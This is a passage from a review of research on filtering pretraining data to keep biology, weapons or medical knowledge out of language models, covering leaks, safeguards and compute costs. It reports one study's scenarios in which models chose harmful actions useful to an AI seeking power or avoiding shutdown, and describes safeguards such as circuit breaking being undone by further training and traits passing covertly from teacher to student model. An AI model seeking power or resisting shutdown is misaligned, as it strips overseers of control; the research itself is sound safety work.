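A failed experiment in the same study supports the second explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the target documents to teach false biology, then trained filtered models on them, hoping to lower the scores further. The scores often rose instead. Models should not learn correct facts from false documents, so the team suspects that the models became familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

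The study trained one model per filter, and its general tests show how much single runs can vary. On LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, the full-corpus model scored 47 per cent and one of the filtered models scored 54. Removing biology is unlikely to have caused that gain. The fall on WMDP-Bio is more reliable because it occurred in all four filtered models, but the differences between the filters are too small to rank them. The study also had no control model trained with the same amount of text removed at random, but the average score on the general tests held steady, so the loss of text alone is unlikely to have caused the fall.

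### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model that fails a test may lack the knowledge or may have it without showing it. Further training helps to tell which. Hidden knowledge should come back quickly, perhaps even after training on unrelated text, whereas a model that never learned something has to learn it from the new text.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with full-corpus models protected by a safeguard called circuit breaking. This training, done after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal activity whenever it processes text on the target subject. On the first tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. The team then trained both kinds of model further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. The safeguard soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. This is good evidence that circuit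 breaking had only hidden the knowledge that filtering kept out.

The team also tested how well the models resisted further training on the target subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is a small amount in absolute terms. It is also small compared with what the word-list filter removed from the main phase, which was about 42 billion tokens, nearly 140 times as much, if the flagged documents were of average length. Some of the resistance may therefore come from missing background in ordinary biology, which the filtered models would have to learn along with the target knowledge. Comparing broad and narrow filters could show how much of the resistance this explains. The team trained a model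 with a narrower filter, which removed 0.94 per cent of the documents in the main phase, but did not include it in these tests.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a fact given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

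The filter thus removed facts but left the ability to find and understand them in a text, which a model can learn from documents on any subject. Models with circuit breaking did badly on these questions even when given the abstract. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of text on the filtered subject, wherever the facts come from, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering.

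The result covers only a simple use, picking an answer out of an abstract. Combining several papers into a plan or noticing that a method will fail is much harder, and the filtered models may lack some of the background these tasks need. Similarly, worked examples in the prompt did not help Li and colleagues' elementary-school model with advanced mathematics.

### Anthropic's paired runs

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic carried out a similar removal, targeting harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on the full corpus and one on a filtered corpus with the same number of documents. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

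The team built several classifiers to find the target text and compared them by F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged documents that belong to the target). A perfect classifier scores 1. No labelled collection of such documents existed, so the team had a language model write the test documents by answering harmful and harmless science questions. The best classifier, a large model given written instructions, scored 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

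The ranking reversed when the team used the classifiers as filters. Filtering with the small classifier reduced harmful knowledge, but a two-step filter that added the large model did not, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge test than the full-corpus model. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones they had used to compare the classifiers. A classifier's F1 score can therefore be a poor predictor of how filtering with it will affect a model.

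With the small classifier, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues report this as a reduction of 33 per cent, because they count only the margin over the 25 per cent that guessing would give:

reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The full-corpus model scored not far above chance, so small errors in either score matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues give each score as accurate to ±0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the scores runs from about 1.8 to 4.0 points, or roughly 20 to 45 per cent of the full-corpus model's margin over chance. They also tried several thresholds for removing a document and reported this result for one of them, which may make the filter look somewhat better than it is.

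Scores on general knowledge, ordinary prose, computer code, and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

### Removing words instead of documents

These filters keep or discard whole documents, but many documents mix subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a web page about growing vegetables in water that mentions in passing that fresh produce can carry *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter can remove the medical remark only by deleting the gardening advice too. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead.

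Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related field. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared two ways of removing a token. Loss masking lets the model read the medical words but doesn't train it to predict them. Token removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

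Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a single word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small, fast classifier on these labels and used it to label the corpus.

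To compare the two kinds of filter, the researchers removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens and trained 521-million-parameter models on the remaining text. Whenever the two filters impaired the models' prediction of medical text equally, the token filter impaired their prediction of biology papers less.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown. They measure a filtered model's loss, its average surprise per token, on medical papers. From a series of full-corpus models of different sizes, they then estimate how much computation ordinary training needs to reach the same loss:

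slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation with which full-corpus training reaches the same loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Ordinary training would have matched the token-removal model at predicting medical papers with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

The figure of 7,000 can be converted to an equivalent model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, and 1.8 billion divided by 84 is about 21 million. After token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model therefore predicted medical papers about as well as a 21-million-parameter model trained on the full corpus. After document filtering, it matched one with about 330 million parameters.

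The smallest model trained had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating the trend for full-corpus models below the measured range. The slowdown is certainly large, but its exact size is less well established than the figure of 30 for document filtering, which falls well within that range.

Loss on medical text also favours loss masking, because it measures how well a model predicts that text, which is exactly what loss masking stops training. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on medical exam questions, and the filtered models scored close to chance. Scores on other subjects stayed about the same, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. The models also wrote answers to common health questions, which another language model graded. Models trained with token filtering gave correct answers at most a tenth as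 often as the model trained on the full corpus, and one filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

### Larger models and wrong labels

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter, and Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective with scale. This does not mean that larger filtered models know less medicine than smaller ones. If loss falls along a straight line when both loss and computation are on logarithmic scales, with slope *b* for full-corpus models and a shallower slope *b*′ for filtered ones, it follows that:

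log(slowdown) = constant + (1 − *b*′ ÷ *b*) × log(computation)

Suppose that *b* is 0.05 and *b*′ is 0.04. With 1,000 times the computation, the slowdown becomes four times as large, even though the filtered model also improves. Its loss falls by 24 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the full-corpus model.

Measured this way, the trend is compatible with Briakou and colleagues' experiments, in which removing translations lowered a larger model's score by fewer points than a smaller one's. A developer who wants to keep a model below a dangerous level of ability has to look at the filtered model's score rather than the slowdown, because that score may still rise with size. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn the target from the few examples the filter misses.

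They also studied how much wrong labels matter. Measured against the labels from the sparse autoencoder, their best classifier was wrong about 11 per cent of the time. They made it worse on purpose by reversing a random share of its labels. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* the share reversed, the new error rate is:

error rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

When *a* is 0.89, reversing one label in ten raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. Even small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, but once the rate was high, further errors made little difference.

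A poor classifier can still be useful if it removes too much. When Rathi and Radford set the classifier to flag more tokens, the models lost more medical ability relative to their other abilities, but they also became somewhat worse at everything. A much larger model might make up this general loss by learning ordinary subjects from the ordinary text that remains, while having almost no medical text to learn from. This is a projection, since the tests only went up to 521 million parameters.

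Coarse labels did less harm than random errors. The team trained a token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, so every word in a medical document counted as medical. Filters trained on these labels were only slightly worse than filters trained on token labels, but the gap grew with model size.

Models trained with medical tokens removed could still recognise medicine as a subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The token-filtered models declined twice as many medical questions as full-corpus models did, without declining noticeably more of the others. Models trained on filtered documents declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that, after token removal, a model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, these models were worse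 than full-corpus models at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were equally unfamiliar.

### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could use the filtered-out documents to make the missing knowledge harder to learn later, instead of discarding them. They also chose medicine as the target and trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. Their filter removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the parameters in the opposite direction to make that text less probable.

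To measure the effect, they trained each finished model further on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the full-corpus model of the same size did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took, averaged over three runs of this further training. For the fourth column, they applied machine unlearning to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
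|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the model needed about 20 times as much medical text with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression also made correct answers to medical questions much less probable than filtering alone did. The side effects were modest. Correct answers to biology questions became slightly less probable, and prediction of ordinary web text hardly changed. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model from scratch for each entry and used somewhat different settings at the largest size, so the growth of suppression's advantage from row to row is less certain than the advantage within each row.

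These amounts are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in the biology experiment. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of what the largest model had trained on. But O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. A model can improve at prediction by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style, long before it knows many of the facts. Glarou and Jaggi's full-corpus model had also trained on only about 21 billion tokens, so its performance was easier to match.

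The advantage of token filtering also varies between studies. The largest model in the table needed about twice as much medical text after token filtering as after document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the ratio was almost nine at 1.8 billion parameters. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also removed different shares of the corpus.

A model trained with suppression is weak both because it lacks evidence and because it was trained against the target, so it is no longer a filtered model in the sense of controlled rearing. The random tokens in the experiment on parallel structures had the same combined effect. Only the results for document filtering by itself show what the medical text contributed.

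### Removing discussion of AI

Filtering may work less well on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents but can develop a tendency such as rudeness without any particular piece of knowledge.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested a model's inclination to behave badly. They suspected that models do so partly because so much of their training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the corpus, and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then gave the model scenarios in which it was an AI assistant choosing between two actions, one of them harmful but useful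 to an AI seeking power or trying to avoid being shut down.

The full-corpus model chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI to the full corpus, about 1 per cent of the total, lowered the figure to 9 per cent. Adding documents about badly behaved AI instead raised it to 51 per cent. On questions for which the team had written no documents, the figures were 40 per cent for the full corpus, 22 per cent after filtering, 6 per cent with the documents about well-behaved AI and 40 per cent with those about badly behaved AI.

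With two options, 45 per cent is close to chance, so the full-corpus model did not clearly lean towards harm. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

One objection to such filtering is that a model needs to learn about misbehaviour to recognise and avoid it. Tice and colleagues largely agree. Their filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of AI facing a serious choice, while many of the documents they added describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it. They therefore favour adding good examples over removing bad ones, but would still filter out certain details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

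## How removed material leaks back, and what else a filter changes

A filtered model can pass its test because it generalised from related text, or because some of the target stayed in its training data. Suppose two filtered models both choose the right sentence in 80 per cent of minimal pairs, but the first trained on no instances of the construction and the second on 2,000 that a parser had mislabelled. An experimenter can only tell them apart by examining the training data or by training more models.

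### Where a leak ends and generalisation begins

One workable rule is to check each remaining passage by itself. The target has leaked if any single passage shows or states it, and the model has generalised if it could only have reached the target by combining passages that do neither. The table applies this rule to a word order and to the founding date of an invented town.

| Remaining text | Target: the order of "a beautiful five days" | Target: the town's founding in 1852 |
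|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Five days, all beautiful": no leak | "The town dates from 1852": leak |
| Misspelling | "A beutiful five days": leak | "Fuonded in 1852": leak |
| Translation | "Cinq belles journées": no leak | "Fondée en 1852": leak |
| Description that avoids the form | "The adjective may stand between the article and the numeral": leak | "Founded two years after the railway came", with the railway's date on another page: no leak |

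A paraphrase or translation keeps the content but changes the wording, so it can leak a fact but not an English word order. A misspelling usually preserves both content and wording. The one phrase that Misra and Mahowald's detector missed in its last check is an exception. In that phrase, "pounds" was misspelled as "pound", which removed the plural noun that makes the construction unusual.

The description of the word order is the hardest case. It contains no example, and a small model probably can't turn a stated rule into a preference between sentences, though larger models sometimes can. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which models fine-tuned on descriptions such as "Pangolin AI responds in German" then behaved as described without any examples. With large models, it is safer to remove such descriptions too.

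A model that works out the founding date from the railway has generalised under this rule. A researcher studying learning would count that as a finding, but a developer who wanted to keep the date out of the model would count it as a failure, and would have to search the corpus for hints about the date as well as direct statements of it.

### What 95 per cent recall leaves behind

Even a filter with high recall can leave a lot of target text in a large corpus. If the target makes up 1 per cent of a 500-billion-token corpus, it accounts for 5 billion tokens. A filter with 95 per cent recall removes 4.75 billion of them and leaves 250 million.

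| Filter recall | Target tokens left | Share of the filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 million | 0.1% |
| 95% | 250 million | 0.05% |
| 99% | 50 million | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 5 million | 0.001% |

The 250 million tokens are three times the size of the corpus that Patil and colleagues used to study grammar. O'Brien and colleagues used somewhat more, 305 million, when they tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, but those tokens came in one concentrated block.

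The direct check is to read a random sample of the documents the filter kept. At 95 per cent recall, and with documents of equal length, a sample of 10,000 would include about five that the filter should have removed. Finding exactly five would be consistent with a recall from about 89 to 98 per cent, so even a sample this large gives only a rough estimate.

Researchers can estimate a filter's recall with less reading if they collect true instances by another method and count how many the filter catches, as Misra and Mahowald did with their permissive search. Catching 299 out of 299 would show with 95 per cent confidence that recall is at least 99 per cent. The other method must miss different instances from the filter. If both use the same part-of-speech tagger, they will overlook many of the same sentences and the estimate will be too high.

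### Tagging and parsing errors

Patil and colleagues ran each filter on the test sentences it was supposed to match, and the filters caught between 92 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the test. The filter for phrases like "these gray books" caught an average of about 94 per cent across its four tests. It removed 1.14 per cent of the corpus, or about 35,000 sentences. If it also caught 94 per cent of such sentences in Wikipedia and removed no others, about 1,900 remained in the final training text. That is nearly the total number of phrases like "a beautiful five days" that Misra and Mahowald found in BabyLM.

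A second parser can expose some of these errors. Dai and colleagues found additional passives with a newer version of their parser. If all of them were genuine, the older version had missed more than a third of the total. Some may be false positives, so someone would have to read a sample of the sentences on which the two versions disagree.

Influence functions can also help find instances that a filter missed. Dai and colleagues found that known direct evidence was more common among the 60,000 most influential sentences than in the corpus as a whole, although its median share of them was only 5.7 per cent. Missed instances should therefore also be more common near the top of a ranking made from a filtered model, so an experimenter could look there. The method works less well if thousands of instances remain. They can substitute for one another, so removing any one changes little and each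 may get a low score.

### Copies, misspellings and other languages

Searches for exact matches miss near-duplicates, which explained many of the passages that Liu and colleagues' models completed even after those passages were removed. In a second experiment, the researchers tested how much a copy can differ from a text and still let a model learn that text. They chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, such as part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made 2,000 corrupted versions of each. They then fine-tuned Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models (2024), with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on these versions.

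Even when half the tokens in each version were replaced at random, the smallest model learned to reproduce the original word for word, because each version preserved a different half. Randomly changing letter case also usually failed to hide the text. Short excerpts surrounded by random tokens taught much less, and most models failed to learn the text from 25-token excerpts. Larger models generally recovered more.

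These models trained on hundreds or thousands of corrupted copies of one text in a short time, which rarely happens in pretraining. A few misspelt copies in a large corpus would have much less effect. But the experiment shows that a search for exact word sequences can miss a text that is still fully recoverable from the corpus. Standardising case, punctuation and spelling before the search would catch many corrupted copies, and counting the edits that separate two passages would catch more.

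An English word list won't find a fact stated in French, so translations require a separate search. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that supposedly English corpora can contain hundreds of millions of foreign-language tokens. An experimenter can translate the word list and also ask the test questions in the other languages. If a filtered model answers a question correctly in French but not in English, it probably learned the fact from French text.

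### Facts that no single document states

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model can infer a fact from hints spread across separate training examples. They gave five large cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each, giving its distance and direction from cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The statements identified the city only in combination. A distance from Sydney places the unknown city on a circle, a second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which is correct.

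When asked which city the name stood for, the models were right 56 per cent of the time on average. They also gave the right food a probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, so they could use the city's identity to answer other questions.

This is weaker than recovering a fact removed from the corpus, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new name with it. Another task required more inference. The models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions and then had to write out the functions. They usually managed simple ones, including additions with unfamiliar constants such as *x* + 883, but had difficulty with more complex ones.

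Treutlein and colleagues note that they built these datasets to teach specific hidden facts, whereas ordinary text is more varied and mostly irrelevant. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. This may not hold for later models, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts stated earlier in training to make inferences about later examples.

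A filter that checks documents one at a time will keep these hints, because none of them states the fact. An experimenter can test a suspected set of hints by removing it as well and retraining, as Misra and Mahowald did with phrases like "a few days". Putting the hints in a prompt to see whether the model draws the conclusion would take much less compute, but a negative result can be falsely reassuring. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities from up to 200 statements in a prompt, although it succeeded after fine-tuning on such statements.

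### Leaks that bypass the filtered corpus

A tokenizer built on the unfiltered corpus can carry traces of the target. Most tokenizers give frequent strings of letters their own token, so a token for "salmonella" shows that the word was common. The leak is small because the token contains no information about what the word means. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that a definition of what a model trained on should include information that enters through such preprocessing.

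The tokenizer can also cause the opposite problem. If "salmonella" has its own token but never occurs in the filtered corpus, the model never learns to process that token. The model may then fail a test question containing the word for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of biology. An experimenter can list the tokens that no longer occur in the filtered text, or build a new tokenizer from that text, as Li and colleagues did for their elementary-school model.

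Training after pretraining can bring the target back more directly. Developers often fine-tune a model on questions and answers that another model, called the teacher, may have generated. If the teacher was trained on unfiltered text, its output can contain the removed facts or construction. The experimenter should therefore run the detector on every later dataset and test the model before and after any later training.

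A detector can't find everything that a teacher model passes on to its student. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, and the student acquired the trait too. They did not observe this when the teacher and student came from different base models.

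A filtered model trained from new random parameters should therefore be fairly safe from this route if the teacher is someone else's model. The risk may be greater if the teacher is the full-corpus model from the same experiment, because experimenters often start both models from identical parameters. Cloud and colleagues showed that traits and preferences can transfer, but not that number sequences could teach a removed body of facts.

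Finally, the test can reveal the answer. A question may define the term it asks about, and answer options may contain clues, as they did in the biology test O'Brien and colleagues used. One check is to give the test to a model that can't know the subject. Treutlein and colleagues used another check, asking about one function and measuring how often the model gave the definition of a different one. If a model gives "*x* + 14" equally often whichever function the question names, its correct answers are no evidence that it learned which function is which.

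### Choosing a filter

The removal studies use four main kinds of filter, and each makes characteristic errors.

| Filter | What it looks for | Typical misses | Typical wrong removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Particular words or phrases | Synonyms, misspellings, other languages | Texts that use the words in another sense or in passing |
| Parse or tag pattern | A grammatical structure | Sentences that the parser or tagger analyses wrongly | Other structures that get the same analysis |
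| Document classifier | Resemblance to labelled examples | Brief mentions in documents on other subjects | Unrelated parts of a relevant document |
| Token labels | Words that belong to the target in context | Facts expressed in ordinary words | Words shared with neighbouring subjects |

Pattern matching suits grammar because the target has a fixed form. No pattern describes a subject such as medicine, so a classifier suits it better. Researchers can also combine the two methods, as O'Brien and colleagues did with a word list and a classifier.

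Combined patterns soon become hard to read. Misra and Mahowald's final search pattern for "a beautiful five days" was 326 characters long. *DECAF* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Rogers, 2025) presents a tool that expresses the same search as a short list of conditions: "a" or "an", an adjective, a numeral and a plural noun, in that order and within one sentence. The tool stores the text and its annotations separately in a database, so researchers can add a new kind of annotation without reformatting the corpus. As a demonstration, the team labelled the 115 million words of a BabyLM corpus with 28 kinds of grammatical information. A readable filter makes gaps easier to notice, but errors in the automatic labels it depends on still cause errors in the filtering.

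DECAF can also remove only part of a sentence, such as a relative clause. This preserves more of the corpus but can change the sentence's meaning. For example, removing the relative clause from "People who never sleep die young" leaves "People die young". This matters little in a study of relative clauses but would be a serious problem in a study of facts.

Classifiers and token labels have a further limitation when the target is a capability. Rathi and Radford write that an ideal filter would remove exactly the tokens that improve a dangerous capability, whereas theirs removes tokens on related subjects. A filter of this kind might keep a general text on planning experiments that could help someone develop a weapon, and remove a news report about an attack that wouldn't help anyone build one. Even with perfect recall on its own labels, it can leave much of what supports the capability in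 the corpus.

### What else disappears with the target

A filter that removes whole sentences also removes their other words, their topics and their length. The filter for subjects with a prepositional phrase removed 18.5 per cent of Patil and colleagues' sentences. After they cut both corpora to the same number of sentences, the filtered one had only 95.8 per cent as many tokens. If *L* is the average sentence length in the full corpus, the removed sentences must satisfy:

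0.185 × removed length + 0.815 × 0.958*L* = *L*

The removed sentences were about 18 per cent longer than average, at roughly 32 tokens compared with 27. Across the 16 corpora, total token count and perplexity had a correlation of about −0.97 for both architectures, so models trained on fewer tokens were consistently worse at predicting text.

Removing subjects with prepositional phrases also affected a test that the filter did not target. The LSTMs' accuracy on agreement across a relative clause, as in "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", fell by 7.4 points. It fell by 8.3 points under the filter meant for that test, which removed subjects with relative clauses. The LSTMs may have learned to connect a verb with a distant subject from subjects with prepositional phrases, or the filtered corpus may have contained fewer long sentences. The transformers lost less than a point from the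 first filter and 8.7 from the second, so their results give little sign of either effect.

Filters can also change the mixture of sources, which differ in style. In the BabyLM corpus that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues analysed, sentences average about 5 words in the conversations with children, 15 in Wikipedia and 20 in the books. The first person is almost never used in Wikipedia, so a filter that removes text containing "I" or "we" would cut mostly from the other sources and leave a more encyclopedic corpus. A model trained on it might do badly on everyday sentences, even those without either pronoun.

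Removing a word from only one kind of context creates an artificial gap, which could act as indirect negative evidence that the word can't appear there. After Patil and colleagues removed every sentence with "woman" as its subject, for example, the word remained common as an object, so a model could learn that "woman" can't be a subject. Most of this effect should cancel out in their test, because it compares "woman" and "women" in the same position and both had lost their uses as subjects. It would not cancel out in a study that measured the probability of a single sentence.

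### Side effects of filling the gap

Replacing the removed text introduces other changes. Misra and Mahowald repeated some of the remaining sentences, and their models went through the corpus up to 20 times, so a sentence they duplicated once could appear 40 times in training. This repetition increases memorization. Using new text avoids the repetition, but it may change the topics or add indirect evidence of the target phenomenon.

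The position of the replacement text can also matter. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained models with 14 million parameters on a version of BabyLM with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They put most of the sentences with one gender in the first half of training and most of those with the other in the second. The models' preferences about which gender goes with an occupation reversed during training, ending in favour of the gender more common in the second half. Placing all the replacement text at the end of a corpus could give it too much influence, so spreading it evenly is better.

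### Separating these effects from the target's

Some differences between models have nothing to do with the filter. Dai and colleagues scored their rebuilt full-corpus transformers and Patil and colleagues' originals on the same test pairs. The two sets' average scores differed by a median of 0.5 points across the 15 phenomena, but by 3.2 points for one kind of "herself" test and 3.7 for words like "any" after a negation. Many of the accuracy differences in Patil and colleagues' study are no larger. Training two sets of full-corpus models and comparing their accuracy would show how large a difference can arise without any filter.

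Matched random removal controls for a filter's side effects only on the properties that were matched. None of the grammar studies matched all four of topic, source, sentence length and word frequency, so a drop in performance may still come partly from a change in the kind of text that remains.

Another useful control would leave the target in the corpus and remove only the documents that the filter removes by mistake. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, these would be the documents that the word list flagged and the classifier then judged harmless. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with and without the classifier, which shows what those documents add once the target is gone. They did not train a model that lacked only those documents, so they did not separately measure the damage from removing too much.

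The most informative missing control for leaks is to put known numbers of real instances back in graded steps, which none of the grammar studies has done. An experimenter could use the results to correct the filtered model's score. If accuracy rose by 2 points for every 100 restored instances, and the filter had missed about 150, those missed instances would account for about 3 points. This could be an underestimate, because the first few instances may raise accuracy more than later ones. Rathi and Radford's tests with deliberately wrong labels suggest this, since the first errors weakened their filter the most.

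## What the experiments cost, and cheaper substitutes

More seeds, matched random removals and graded restorations of the target would resolve many doubts about removal experiments, but each of them adds training runs. Researchers estimate the computation in one run with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the model goes through a text 40 times, each token in it is counted 40 times.

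The number of runs depends on the design:

runs = filtered corpora × seeds + control runs

The control runs include the full-corpus models and any models trained after a matched random removal, and these need several seeds too.

### A small run and a large one

The table compares training runs for one of Patil and colleagues' transformers and one of O'Brien and colleagues' biology models. The transformer made 40 passes through about 66 million tokens, 80 per cent of the original Wikipedia corpus. Its training time comes from Dai and colleagues' rebuilt version. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, here an Nvidia H100.

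| | Grammar transformer | Biology model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 67 million | 6.86 billion | 102 |
| Tokens processed | 2.6 billion | 550 billion | 208 |
| Operations by the rule | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10²² | 21,000 |
| GPU-hours | 23 | 15,632 | 680 |

Training the biology model took 21,000 times as many operations as training the small model but only 680 times as many GPU-hours, because the small run used little of its processor's capacity. It performed about 13 trillion operations per second, while O'Brien and colleagues measured 558 trillion per processor. The small run processed only 32 sentences at a time, too few to use an H100 fully, so several such runs could probably share one.

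The rule also underestimates the compute used in the large run. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, for a total of 3.1 × 10²² operations, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later.

### How the runs add up

To test their influence estimates, Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with text removed and five on the full corpus. The training took about 5,700 GPU-hours, a little over a third of what one biology run took. The main test used 75 of the 270 models, and most of the others were controls.

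The team retrained each model for 40 passes through the corpus but tested it at the pass where its full-corpus counterpart had predicted new text best, which was between the 14th and the 17th. Stopping there would have saved about 60 per cent of the computation, although the team also tried other stopping points as a check.

Wang and colleagues trained 90 filtered models to test whether a model learns to avoid "laughed me" from seeing "made me laugh". Of these, 60 were for the six main verbs, 20 for two comparison verbs and 10 for the removal across all verbs. Further checks took additional runs. They say they studied only one phenomenon because of the number of runs required. But each run made only three passes through 26 million words, and by the rule all 90 together took less computation than five of Patil and colleagues' transformers.

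O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining under a single contract for 476,000 US dollars. They released models with six combinations of filters for the main and final phases, but only four different main phases. Training each main phase once and branching from it would reduce the total for six such models from 3.3 trillion tokens to 2.3 trillion.

### Building and running the filter

When the target is grammatical, people do much of the extra work, such as writing search patterns and sorting the matches by hand. When it is a broad subject, filtering takes a lot of computation. O'Brien and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter language model extract key terms from 15,231 papers and then check each term, which left 6,178 terms. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98 per cent of those on the target subject, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were on that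 subject, depending on the test collection. To train the second-stage classifier, they had language models label about 75,000 web documents and rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles.

Building this filter and applying it to both phases took 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 per cent of one training run. About 70 per cent of those operations went into building the filter. Running the classifier took little compute because it read only the documents that the word list had flagged.

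The share of processor time was much larger, at 18 per cent of a training run's. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. This method would also take too much compute for a small study, since building the filter alone took about 170 times as many operations as training one of Patil and colleagues' transformers.

A classifier that reads the whole corpus costs more. It only makes predictions, so it needs about two operations per parameter and token, compared with six for training:

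classifier's cost ÷ cost of one training pass ≈ classifier's parameters ÷ (3 × model's parameters)

Rathi and Radford got their first medical labels from the internal activity of a 9-billion-parameter model. By this formula, labelling the whole corpus that way would have taken 1.7 times as much compute as training their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. They instead used a classifier with 224 million parameters. Running it takes about 4 per cent as much compute as training the largest model, but 1.2 times as much as training the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. The labels can be reused for every model trained on the same text, so labelling adds less compute per model when there are many runs.

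### Several experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed per experiment by running ten experiments in one training run. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8 per cent of the training text. The researchers also didn't need to train a second model on the unchanged text, because they could compare theirs with the published OLMo-2-1B. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments did not target, their model scored 55.15 per cent and the original 55.51 per cent, so the changes did little harm to general performance.

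When ten experiments share one training run, the result of each is valid only if the other nine do not affect it. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution no matter which of the others are in the run. Checking this directly for ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs, one for every possible combination.

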